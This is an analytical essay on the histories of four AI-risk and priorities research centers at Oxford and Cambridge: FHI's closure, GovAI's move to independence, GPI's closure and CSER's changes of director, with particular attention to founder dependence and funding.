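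Some students thought this was not enough. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a classics student who also studied philosophy, told Cherwell that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. Joyce Ekakoro, who was taking a degree partly taught by the faculty, said the email had tainted her time at Oxford and that she hoped the university would act. The faculty clearly had to respond to them. Still, it was now helping to investigate the head of an institute it had quarreled with for years, and it had already published its opinion of his views.

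The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation. It wrote to him with its conclusions on August 10, 2023, seven months after the apology, and he then returned to his duties. Bostrom added an excerpt from the letter to his apology. In it, the university says that it does not consider him a racist, regards his apology as sincere, and is encouraged by the "self-education" he had begun. Bostrom chose the excerpt, and it has a gap in the middle, so the rest of the letter may have been less friendly. But the central finding is clear, and Ough also reports that the university decided in Bostrom's favor.

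The conditions of the suspension did more damage to FHI than the finding could repair. They barred Bostrom from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for the institute. His staff, who could see that FHI was in danger, asked the university what it intended. According to Ough, the university refused to discuss this because it was a matter for the director. A former colleague described Bostrom as "an extreme stickler for rules", so he probably did not advise his staff privately either.

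An interim director could have broken this deadlock by giving the university somebody to talk to, but Ough mentions none. The university had created the vacancy and bears most of the responsibility for leaving it open. But FHI had made the problem worse by never having an executive director or deputy whom the university recognized as able to speak for the institute. FHI received a point for dependence on Bostrom in its dealings with Oxford, which was debatable on the evidence from 2019. The events of 2023 support it, although several people who might have stood in for him had left by then.

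Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, blames Bostrom's style of leadership. Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that she considers him autocratic and thinks he overrode signs that something was wrong. She calls stubbornness a good quality in a philosopher but a doubtful one in the head of an institute with difficult politics to manage. Cremer is not a sympathetic witness, since she also thinks much of FHI's research was poor. But her criticism of his leadership style is close to that of Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both admired his intellectual leadership.

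### Four rescue plans

FHI's senior staff spent the institute's last years looking for a way to save it. Ough describes four plans but does not date them, so staff may have begun discussing some of them before the suspension.

The least drastic option was for Bostrom to keep directing the research while a chief executive took over the management. CSER had an executive director from early on, and the change would have addressed most of the complaints in Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter. Ough does not say why the plan failed. The hiring freeze was a likely obstacle, because hiring a chief executive from outside would have required the faculty to make an exception for an institute it no longer trusted. Promoting someone from inside was harder once Singh had left. The plan might well have worked in 2018, when FHI had just won its largest grant and the faculty had not yet restricted the institute.

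Another idea was for FHI to join one of Oxford's colleges. Most colleges govern themselves and employ their own staff, so FHI could have left the faculty's administration and kept the Oxford name. Again, Ough does not explain why this did not happen. Any governing body would have hesitated to take on a group with fixed-term funding and a long record of administrative friction. After January 2023, at least until August, a college would also have been taking on a director whose views the university had publicly condemned.

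The two sides discussed the proposed move to the Faculty of Physics. The move made some sense because Sandberg was working on the physical limits of what advanced civilizations could achieve, and FHI had long employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. But Oxford made it hard to cross disciplines. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

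FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer. Ough reports the suspicion but gives no evidence for it, and the motive is puzzling, because if the philosophers found FHI a burden, they had good reason to let the physicists take it. The philosophers may have told the physicists frankly what FHI was like to manage, which would have looked like sabotage to FHI's staff. Or the physicists may have lost interest on their own.

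Leaving the university was the only plan that did not require another part of Oxford to take FHI in. The AI governance group had already left in 2021, and since 2020 Bostrom had chaired an outside charity meant to support FHI. The plan failed because the staff were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford. FHI's grants also belonged legally to the university, but this was probably a smaller obstacle, because Open Philanthropy had already paid some of FHI's costs through an outside charity and could have done so again.

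In hindsight, leaving Oxford was the best of the four plans. The staff were understandably reluctant, because a post there gave their unusual questions a respectability that a new nonprofit would have had to earn. But by 2023, being part of the university also prevented them from hiring, raising money or getting an answer about their future. All four plans presumably also needed Bostrom's agreement, and for much of that year nobody at FHI could ask him for it.

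### From the contract decision to the closure

Bostrom returned in August, but the institute did not recover. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. According to Sandberg, the faculty announced this decision at the time, so some people at FHI must have known that the institute would close.

Others learned of the closure by accident. Lewis Hammond, the AI researcher who had joined in 2019, was at his desk in Trajan House in March 2024 when a university IT worker told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. He told Ough that hearing it this way didn't surprise him and was typical of how the university communicated by then. He and his colleagues had been in a "weird limbo for ages".

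The dates fit Oxford's ordinary procedure for ending fixed-term contracts, though nobody has published when the last contracts ended. If they ended in mid-April, the faculty had to review them by mid-December, four months ahead, and send the letters of expiry by mid-March. This reconstruction is plausible but unconfirmed, and it would mean that Oxford closed the institute largely through routine paperwork.

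Sandberg's final report went into Oxford's research archive on April 12, and FHI closed four days later. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He told Ough that the closure was a relief because he had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out". Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been at FHI since its early years, took the remaining staff and some friends to the Holly Bush pub in Oxford for what they now call the wake. He told them that the closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to bring it about. Afterward he posted the closing statement on the institute's website. University staff told the other tenants of Trajan House that they could not use the empty room.

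Oxford gave no public reason for closing FHI. Its spokesperson told Cherwell that the university had taken a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution to the study of humanity's future (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). Bostrom has reported that the university's private explanation was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted him.

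Taken literally, this explanation doesn't account well for the timing. FHI had been most difficult to administer in 2019, when it had about 40 people and a large grant to spend, and by late 2023 it was a fraction of that size. The timing makes more sense if patience with FHI had run out. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that the lab was designed to replace FHI, with entirely new staff and more attention to classical philosophy. He may be reading too much into it, but the faculty evidently had room for a different center on AI's future.

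### Did the email cause the closure?

Bostrom asked the university whether the email had anything to do with its decision, and he says the university told him it had not. This denial is weak evidence, because Oxford had just found that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere, so it could hardly have admitted to closing his institute over the same email.

The order of events is better evidence that the email, which surfaced in 2023, was not the main cause of FHI's closure. The faculty had stopped FHI from hiring and raising money more than two years earlier, and by the time the email came to light the institute had lost its largest group and many of its best people. One FHI veteran told Ough that in a 2019 session, staff listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some version of administrative trouble, and some specifically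 mentioned a hiring freeze.

Even if Torres had never searched the archive, the faculty would also have faced decisions about much of FHI's remaining staff around late 2023, because anyone who joined on a three-year contract just before the freeze would have reached the end of it by then. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg acknowledges that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". He attributes the closure to FHI's poor fit with the administrative culture around it and does not mention the email. Since he had shared the apology for Bostrom and defended him, the omission is weak evidence that the email played no part.

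The email arguably still mattered. It led to Bostrom's suspension, which took up much of FHI's last full year and left the institute with nobody the university would talk to about its future. It gave any college or department considering a rescue an obvious reason to decline. It also let Oxford close FHI with less damage to its own reputation. Cherwell's headline about the closure quoted Torres's description of FHI's work as "eugenics on steroids", and the article mentioned the email before the university's statement.

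The email probably made a rescue much less likely but did not cause the closure. Without it, FHI might have lasted a year or two longer, or its senior staff might have negotiated a move while they still had a director to negotiate for them. It would probably not have survived in the Faculty of Philosophy, because the freeze was enough to end an institute that depended on short contracts. The faculty could still have saved FHI by lifting the freeze in August 2023, when the university cleared Bostrom, but within a few months it decided to let the remaining contracts expire.

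### Where the staff went

Bostrom's curriculum vitae gives 2024 as the last year of his Oxford professorship. He is now the founder and director of research of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to *Media resources and contact information*, a page on one of his websites. The initiative registered as a company in Britain in August 2023, the same month the university cleared him, so somebody was preparing an alternative to FHI before the faculty made its final decision. Bostrom told Ough that he was enjoying being "a free man" and had had enough of academia.

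Sandberg still lives in Oxford but does much of his work through the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he writes that he hopes its new Mimir Centre will become something like FHI for northern Europe. The institute is academic but does not belong to a university, and Sandberg doubts that universities are still the best place for the research he wants to do.

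Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who stayed with FHI to the end, still works on AI governance and strategy. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, is chief mathematician at a company he co-founded that is trying to develop safe AI. Ord first went to the Oxford Martin School, whose founder had paid for FHI's first years. By 2025 he had joined Fin Moorhouse, another former FHI researcher, at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is based in Oxford but is not affiliated with the university.

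## The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Global Priorities Institute

Comparing FHI with two other Oxford centers helps show how much of its fate was due to Bostrom. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments, companies and other institutions should handle advanced AI. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how people who want to do as much good as possible should choose between causes. The Faculty of Philosophy hosted all three centers, and Open Philanthropy was a major donor to each. By late 2021 they also shared a building, Trajan House. Their research overlapped too. GPI and GovAI both list among their publications a paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek on economic growth under advanced AI.

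Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and left for Google DeepMind in 2021. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor, was the first director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) and stepped down in 2022. GovAI has since grown larger than the Future of Humanity Institute ever was, while GPI closed in July 2025.

### GovAI's exit from Oxford

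GovAI traces its origins to a research group at Yale in 2016 and the program that Dafoe started at Oxford in 2017, which took its present name in 2018. It was part of FHI and used the Faculty of Philosophy's administration. For example, its annual report (GovAI, 2020) gave a faculty email address for job inquiries. FHI never meant to keep such groups permanently. Sandberg describes its usual method as developing a neglected topic in a "sheltered FHI greenhouse" and then letting it become independent once it was established.

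GovAI's actual departure from Oxford was less planned than that. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered Dafoe a senior job, and Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold both posts. GovAI could remain an Oxford center only if he kept his university post. In *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, GovAI presented independence as its response to these constraints. It also cited a nonprofit's much lower administrative overhead and the fact that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

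FHI's hiring freeze, then in force, probably made leaving more attractive, though GovAI did not mention it. In his review of GovAI's year, Ben Garfinkel, Dafoe's successor, wrote that leaving had given the group more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and program development. The faculty had restricted the first two at FHI. Garfinkel also publicly thanked Oxford for being an excellent initial home.

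EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence to June 2021, and GovAI (2023) dates the relaunch to October 29. In the months between, three staff members did most of the work of making GovAI independent. They arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism to act as fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers a new group's money. GovAI also set up an advisory board and raised $3.8 million for the coming years. Its funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

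FHI could in principle have left Oxford the same way. The move was easier for GovAI because it was smaller and could not have stayed as it was anyway. Still, its exit shows that an Oxford group with willing donors could become a working nonprofit in well under a year, without first setting up its own legal entity.

Leaving also raised a concern about conflicts of interest. A forum commenter called ofer pointed out that GovAI studied the regulation of AI companies and would now have a leader employed by one of them. GovAI replied that it was aiming for a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions. It later published a policy on such conflicts and said that it did not currently accept money from private companies. These precautions are reasonable but don't fully answer the objection,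 because a leader can influence what a group studies without taking part in any particular decision. The objection became much weaker when Dafoe took a smaller role than GovAI had first announced.

### From Dafoe to Garfinkel

GovAI originally said Dafoe would stay on as co-leader. By the relaunch he was president, an advisory post, and Garfinkel was leading the organization as acting director. GovAI introduced Garfinkel as a founding member of the Yale group who had been involved for five years. He was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team, so the two organizations did not separate all at once.

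Several things made this succession easier. Garfinkel already knew the work and the people, and Dafoe remained available for advice and joint research. GovAI also started looking almost immediately for a chief of staff to take over a range of important duties that the director had mostly handled. FHI had discussed making this change but never did.

Just before the handover, GovAI still depended on its founder in some ways, and it earns three of the five points for founder dependence. Dafoe held the top post and had written the group's 2018 research agenda. The third point, for dealings with the host, is debatable because other people handled much of the administration, but GovAI earns it because Oxford had tied the center's status to Dafoe's own job. GovAI does not earn the point for money, because it raised $3.8 million in the year that Dafoe handed over, and no funder is known to have made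 his leadership a condition. It also does not earn the point for public recognition, because the public did not know it mainly through him.

GovAI therefore scored only one point below FHI on founder dependence, yet it easily survived its founder's departure. Some of that dependence came from Oxford's rules. Once GovAI left the university, its legal standing no longer depended on Dafoe being a professor there, and it could appoint someone else.

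### GovAI in 2025 and 2026

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 a year earlier, according to its annual report (GovAI 2026). FHI had the same number at its peak. Another six people were due to start at GovAI in January. GovAI's spending almost doubled in 2025 to $11.9 million, roughly three times what it had raised in 2021 to support several years' work. About 60% of the 2025 spending went on staff, including visiting fellows, and about 20% on offices and equipment.

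GovAI moved its office from Oxford to central London in April 2025. That fall it ran its three-month fellowship in Washington for the first time. Its fellowship programs received 18,000 applications in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total, which suggests that GovAI no longer needs Oxford's name to attract people. Garfinkel still has a small connection to the university, where the Oxford Martin School's page *Ben Garfinkel* lists him as a postdoctoral researcher.

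By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* listed 60 staff, up from 38 in August 2025. Garfinkel was still in charge, now as executive director, but the people below him had changed. John Halstead had become director of research. Markus Anderljung, previously director of policy and research, had become principal researcher, and the head of operations had changed twice since the start of 2025. Dafoe, now a senior director at Google DeepMind, was one of about two dozen outside affiliates. He did not sit on the board, whose members included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator who had criticized FHI's handling of the faculty.

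GovAI still gets most of its money from aligned funders, and in its 2025 report it thanked Coefficient Giving (the renamed Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million, about four-fifths of the total listed in the EA Forum's entry. In February 2025 alone, it awarded GovAI another $3.4 million in two grants. Although GovAI is now independent of Oxford, it still depends on its largest donor, and a change in that donor's priorities could hurt it badly.

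GovAI's research has changed since Dafoe left, and its agenda is certainly no longer chiefly his. Its 2021 publications included a history of the failed 1940s plan for international control of nuclear weapons and several papers on reputation and bargaining between states. In 2025 it worked on safety rules for AI companies, the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism and the cost of data centers in the United Arab Emirates. GovAI has clearly moved from academic political science toward advising governments and companies, but this is probably not mission drift. Both periods of work serve the same aim of helping society through the transition to advanced AI, and GovAI was already becoming more policy-oriented before it left Oxford.

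On this evidence, GovAI is stable. Its subject also became far more important to governments after 2021, and a group advising on AI regulation would probably have found money and recruits in those years under many different directors. Independence allowed GovAI to use that demand, but its stability doesn't prove that leaving a university protects a center from the loss of its founder.

### GPI's start under Greaves

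GPI began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Its initial funding was comfortable compared with FHI's. GPI combined philosophy and economics, later adding psychology, and tried both to answer its questions and to interest other academics in them. It studied AI among other subjects but was never primarily an AI-risk center.

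Greaves worked on consequentialism, population ethics and formal epistemology, according to Rutgers' *Hilary Greaves*, and any large philosophy department would recognize these topics. This did not give her higher formal standing than Bostrom. In its submission to the 2021 REF, Britain's national research assessment, the faculty listed FHI and GPI together among its major research centers and noted that its professors directed them. The faculty was evidently willing to take credit for FHI in the same period that it was stopping the institute from hiring.

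At the end of 2019, GPI scores one point for founder dependence, or possibly two. Greaves had been its only director, and it is unclear whether anyone else had the authority to negotiate with the faculty. GPI does not score the other three points. Its seed money came from several donors, none of whom is known to have insisted on Greaves. The agenda belonged as much to colleagues such as William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, as to her, and she was not as prominent a public figure as Bostrom.

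### Better relations with the same faculty

GPI could hire, which is the clearest sign that the faculty treated it differently from FHI. The Global Priorities Institute's *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy* (2021) advertised a four-year post at Trajan House, with the Faculty of Philosophy as the employer. FHI had offices in the same building that year but could recruit only by negotiating exceptions. FHI's freeze is therefore hard to explain as a general pandemic measure or as hostility to everyone associated with effective altruism.

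In a footnote to his 2024 article on FHI, Ough observed that GPI had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". GPI's record supports the remark, and a faculty that valued peer-reviewed papers and academic careers could easily see the institute's purpose. Its researchers published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and some of their papers argued against giving priority to existential risk. The institute held 20 academic workshops and ran lecture series named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. Young economists from its predoctoral program went on to Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Chicago, among others.

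GPI's jobs also looked more conventional. Its four-year contracts were longer than the two or three years typical at FHI, and the philosophy notice reserved at least half of the researcher's time for the institute's work, leaving room for other research. An earlier notice, GPI's *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, offered a post in partnership with a second department, Oxford's Department of Economics, though the faculty was still the employer.

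Although GPI had good relations with the university, it received some of its funding through an outside charity. In February 2023 Open Philanthropy gave £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs through Effective Ventures Foundation, which had also handled a smaller grant for FHI. Open Philanthropy later awarded another £2,395,000 in two grants, through both Effective Ventures and Oxford. It did not explain this arrangement, but the obvious reason is to avoid the university's overhead and delays. GovAI had also complained about the overhead. A more diplomatic leader than Bostrom could evidently keep the faculty's goodwill, but may still have found it awkward to spend a donor's money at Oxford.

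### Three directors in seven years

Greaves stepped down in 2022 and kept her Oxford professorship. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute. She planned to do more empirical economics, such as research on how policymakers use evidence, and to build a network of economists at other universities. Under Vivalt, GPI also hired in psychology and AI. These changes broadened the agenda without replacing the original purpose, so they do not count as mission drift.

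GPI had found an established academic from the discipline it wanted to strengthen, and there was no public quarrel over the succession. Vivalt had a permanent job elsewhere, as many good candidates for such a post would, and stayed for only about two years before resigning for personal reasons in 2024. Adam Bales, a philosopher at the institute, then became acting director.

GPI apparently never got another permanent director. GovAI had also begun with an acting director, Garfinkel, but he stayed, and the organization could set its own terms for the job. A new GPI director would have had to lead a grant-dependent center inside a university, on whatever contract Oxford offered, which would have given an academic with tenure elsewhere good reason to hesitate.

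### The closure of GPI

The Global Priorities Institute states on its website that it closed at the end of July 2025, seven and a half years after it opened in 2018 and fifteen months after FHI closed. It gives no reason there, but says that a community of interested researchers will continue many threads of its work. Oxford does not appear to have explained the closure publicly either.

A lack of money is a plausible cause of GPI's closure. By late 2024, Open Philanthropy had listed no new grant to GPI for about a year, and Vivalt acknowledged that funding was less freely available than before. She also warned against reading too much into the gap, because GPI had other funders and a grant could pay for activities many years ahead. She attributed a pause in the institute's fellowship program to the researchers' time it required, not a lack of money. Her objections are fair, and they make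 it risky to infer a funding crisis from a list of grants. But she raised them several months before the closure, and GPI's finances could have worsened in the meantime.

The contracts may also have mattered. A four-year post that began in the second half of 2021 would have ended in the second half of 2025. GPI could have extended such contracts or recruited replacements, but both would have required a longer commitment of money and probably a director willing to plan for the next few years. An acting director is badly placed to make that commitment. This explanation fits the timing, although GPI has not published when its contracts ended.

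A more cheerful possibility is that Vivalt's colleagues decided the institute was no longer essential. She had come to see GPI's economics and psychology teams as small bases for work that mostly happened at other universities, and thought this spread was a sign that the field had matured. Her colleagues may have agreed. The closing notice, with its research agendas and long list of publications for others to build on, is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because almost any institute would publish the same things on closing.

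Faculty hostility seems a less likely explanation than it was at FHI, since there is no known hiring freeze, suspension or public dispute. Oxford may simply have been unwilling to make the institute permanent. The most likely explanation is some combination of less certain funding and the lack of a permanent director, at a center to which the university had never made a long-term commitment. Any explanation remains tentative until GPI, Oxford or a major funder says more.

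### Rethinking FHI's closure

GPI's closure weakens the argument that a more cooperative founder would have saved FHI. GPI closed even though it had a less dominant founder, replaced her without a crisis and stayed on good terms with the faculty. A more diplomatic Bostrom could probably have avoided the freeze and kept FHI open beyond 2024, but FHI would still have depended on outside grants and temporary contracts, and the faculty would have had no obvious reason to fund it when the grants ran out.

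Greaves may have been more important to GPI than its score suggests. She had a permanent chair in the faculty and reason to stay in Oxford, and neither of her successors is known to have had such a chair there. The institute may have begun to fail when she stepped down, almost three years before it closed. However, GPI went on hiring and moved into new subjects after she stepped down, which is unusual for a center that cannot manage without its founder.

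GovAI complicates the case against short-term funding. Like GPI, it relied on aligned funders and lost its founding director, yet it grew quickly. Being outside the university must have helped, since GovAI could hire as soon as it had the funds. Its research was also closer to what those funders increasingly wanted. When aligned funders change their minds about which problem is most urgent, a center working on the new priority has a large advantage over one that studies how to choose between problems.

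The three centers differed in location, subject and leadership, so the effect of any one of these is hard to isolate. Their histories still count against a simple rule that founder-dependent centers close early, because FHI depended on its founder far more than GPI did and lasted more than twice as long.

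## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its changes of director

CSER has had more leaders than any of the three Oxford centers, and it is still open. Four people have run it since it began work at Cambridge, one of them twice, and none was a founder. The three founders split among themselves much of the work that Bostrom handled at FHI, so each change of leader was less dangerous. But at the end of 2024, CSER was still trying to secure a permanent post for a director and funding without an end date.

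### Three founders and a manager

Price supplied the academic leadership. In CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director, wrote that the first successful grants had leaned heavily toward philosophy and social science, partly because of the center's initial leadership and reputation. Price's own projects at the time fit this pattern. He was working with Yang Liu on decision theory for advanced AI and starting a project with Adrian Currie on extreme risk and the culture of science.

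Rees, then Astronomer Royal, brought standing and contacts. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* lists him as director of a three-year project that began in December 2019. In January 2020 CSER took on a part-time research assistant, Catherine Richards, whose duties included helping Rees use his expertise and network to benefit the center. Rees also gave lectures and broadcast interviews, and the center built its 2020 conference around the themes of *Our Final Century*, his 2003 book on threats to civilization.

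Tallinn's main contribution was money. After his seed donation, more came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* puts the fund's total at over $200,000 by June 2022, much less than the millions FHI received from Open Philanthropy. Tallinn also sat on CSER's advisory board, as did Rees. If Tallinn lost interest, the center would lose both a donor and an adviser.

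Ó hÉigeartaigh, rather than any of the three, ran the center from day to day. Once it had grant money, he spent much of the first year hiring, and the center grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. He reported that it was badly short of people to manage projects, communications and administration, and that most of its grants could not be used to hire them. He also apologized to the effective altruism community for being out of touch during an exceptionally busy year.

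FHI had the same shortage and relied on a few administrators who worked extraordinary hours. Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen this while working there, and he made operations staff CSER's fundraising priority for the coming year. By August 2016 the center had already hired Catherine Rhodes, who would later succeed him, to research biological risk and manage academic projects.

CSER also had a management board, whose chair was not a founder. CSER (2019) was a public version of one of the staff's regular reports to the board, which the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta then chaired. Dasgupta was a senior professor with his own position in the university, and he knew the work well because he also took part in the research, on population ethics and the loss of species.

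At the end of 2019, CSER scores one point out of five for founder dependence, or two on a generous reading. It gets the point for the top post because Price was academic director and no one else is known to have held that title in those years. It does not get the point for dealings with the host, because it had an executive director. Its funding did not depend on Price either. Rees led the Templeton project, but having a named leader is not enough for the funding point.

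On a generous reading, Rees could get the points for public name and agenda, because he was the founder the public knew best and the center's range of subjects resembled that of his book. The agenda point is doubtful, since the program also reflected the interests of Price, Dasgupta and others. Even two points would leave CSER well below FHI's four.

### From Ó hÉigeartaigh to Rhodes and back

| Leader | Post | Term |
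|---|---|---|
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director | Early years to 2019 or 2020 |
| Catherine Rhodes | Executive director | 2019 or 2020 to 2021 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim director | Until July 2023 |
| Matthew Connelly | Director | July 2023 to about January 2025 |
| S. M. Amadae | Director | Since March 2025 |

The first handover is hard to date exactly. CSER lists Rhodes's term as 2019 to 2021, but other accounts date its start to April 2020. This does not affect the center's score, because someone other than Price was running it on either date.

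CSER does not seem to have given a public reason for the change, but the most likely one is that Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted more time for AI research. He stayed at the center, and by early 2020 he and the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo had recruited a postdoctoral researcher, John Burden, for a project on different paradigms of artificial general intelligence and their risks. Rhodes had been an academic project manager at CSER for three years and was an expert on the international governance of biotechnology. The succession was low-risk, much like GovAI's, because Rhodes knew the staff and Ó hÉigeartaigh was still available.

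Rhodes also took over at a good time financially. In 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned that the center's funding as a whole would end in September 2018 unless it won new grants. It won them, and the largest sources seem to have been a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust and matching funds from philanthropists and foundations. Together with other grants and renewals, these were to support the research from 2019 to 2024. In early 2020 the center was filling up to four research posts funded until August 2024.

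This funding probably puts CSER among the centers supported by general academic funders, because the Templeton Foundation and the Isaac Newton Trust both support research in many fields. The matching funds make this less certain, because some of their donors may have given out of concern about existential risk, as Tallinn did.

CSER kept growing during the pandemic. Its staff worked remotely, and six new researchers joined over a few months, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020). FHI lost its freedom to hire later that year. CSER's growth shows that a British center for existential risk could recruit normally in 2020 if its host let it, but the two centers had different universities, funders and managers, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered most.

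Rhodes left the post in 2021 and became a research affiliate. The reasons are again not public. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned as interim director and stayed until July 2023, possibly for as long as two years.

That is a long time for an interim appointment, and a shortage of money probably explains much of the delay. When the center recruited a director, it acknowledged that it could not have done so without a new donor. The research does not appear to have suffered badly in the meantime. CSER counted 24 publications in 2022, including widely covered papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. It also advised the United Nations, the European Union and several governments.

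The interim period would have been riskier without Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had already done the job for years and wanted to stay. FHI had no such person during Bostrom's suspension. CSER's advantage was partly luck, and it left the center dependent on an early employee, which a score for founder dependence does not measure.

### Connelly's five-year post

On May 15, 2023, CSER announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would become director in July (CSER, 2023). Connelly, who was not an AI specialist, had co-directed Columbia's institute for social and economic research for seven years. From 2009 to 2013 he had also run a research program on global dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. His best-known recent work was on government secrecy, and he was writing a book about how large institutions have predicted and prepared for the end of the world.

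The appointment was a bigger change than the earlier handovers, and was the center's real succession from a founder. Connelly was a senior professor from another university, and he became director rather than executive director under Price, who had retired from Cambridge. Rees publicly welcomed the choice and said that Connelly should offer "a major stimulus" to the center's work. CSER said on the Effective Altruism Forum that Ó hÉigeartaigh would stay on and concentrate on AI governance and safety.

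The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded and that had also funded FHI researchers in 2015. The institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), published on July 5, records a $1 million grant. According to the project summary, the institute's support "over the last year" had enabled CSER to fund a full five-year position for its next director. It is not clear whether the $1 million funded the post or came on top of earlier support.

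Tallinn co-founded both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, which paid for Price's eventual successor. This does not show that Tallinn chose Connelly or even decided on the grant, since the institute had other founders and its own staff. But it weakens the case that CSER had outgrown its founders. CSER could replace Price as an academic leader, but it still needed a donor with close ties to Tallinn to pay for the replacement.

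Connelly stayed for about eighteen months. Columbia offered him a new job as vice dean for AI initiatives, responsible for the ethical and effective use of AI in research and education. There is no sign of a quarrel, and he remained on CSER's advisory board. He had presumably always been able to return to Columbia, and that was more attractive than a five-year contract at Cambridge, however well funded.

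The terms offered to the replacement director were much weaker. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) invited applications by November 25, 2024 for a post initially lasting one year, from January 13, 2025 or soon afterward. The post could be full-time or part-time, or a secondment from another employer. The year was meant to allow time to "develop the case" for a permanent position, which would depend on the success of a new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The new director would also raise funds and lead the effort to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

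There is no public account of what happened to the rest of the money for the five-year post. Connelly served about 18 of the 60 months, so about $700,000 would have remained when he left if the whole $1 million was for the post and CSER spent it at an even rate. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. The Future of Life Institute may have paid in installments or tied its support to Connelly personally. CSER may have kept the money and used it for something else with the donor's agreement.

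The center may also have still had the money but not wanted to commit it. A one-year appointment would let Cambridge see how the degree was doing before promising anybody a longer job. This fits the terms of the advertisement but isn't entirely convincing, because a center with three and a half years of a director's salary available would probably have offered more than one year to attract good candidates.

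The funding that CSER had announced for 2019 to 2024 was also coming to an end, and at least one grant for research posts had been due to expire in August 2024, three months before the advertisement closed. The center may have had newer grants by then. Still, a one-year contract was oddly short for a director asked to secure its long-term future.

GPI had the same difficulty at Oxford after Vivalt left. Both centers wanted an established professor but could not offer the kind of permanent job such a person already had. The difficulty was that neither university had created a lasting post for the founder's successor, and founder dependence explains little of it.

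### Amadae, the master's degree and the endowed chair

S. M. Amadae became director in March 2025, about two months after the advertised starting date. *Sonja Amadae*, a profile on the site of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which now contains CSER, describes her as a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki. Her research covers nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Jessica Bland, the deputy director, was the contact for applicants and provided some continuity between the two directors.

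Amadae was less of an outsider than Connelly had been. She was already a CSER research affiliate and had written about machine learning and nuclear weapons with Shahar Avin, a senior researcher there. Since 2021 she had also directed an international master's program at Helsinki. This experience was useful because her post at CSER might become permanent only if a new master's degree did well.

Her exact terms of appointment are not public, but they were presumably the advertised ones, in which case her first year would have ended around March 2026. She was still in the post after that. On May 5, 2026, the university reported that she, as CSER's "new Director", had warned about a possible nuclear arms race, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* (2026). The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* (2026) also lists her as director.

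Her appointment must therefore have been extended, or have been longer than advertised from the start, and neither would make the post permanent. Her institute profile also calls her Professor of International and Global History, but that title is probably left over from the entry for Connelly, who worked in that field and held that title at Columbia. It is therefore weak evidence that she holds a Cambridge chair. In late 2026 she is most safely described as the director, with no confirmed permanent post.

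The master's degree could make CSER less dependent on research grants. When grants end, a university can let a research group go. A degree brings in fees every year and obliges the university to provide teachers for its students. CSER already had a postgraduate coordinator by the end of Connelly's term. But a degree also requires researchers to spend time on teaching and supervision, which FHI took pride in sparing its own staff.

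It is also risky to rest a director's job on a new degree. The center did not say in the advertisement what would count as success. The degree could be judged on student numbers, fee income or teaching quality, and it could do well on one and badly on another. Its success will also depend on things a director cannot control, such as visa rules and how many other universities offer similar degrees.

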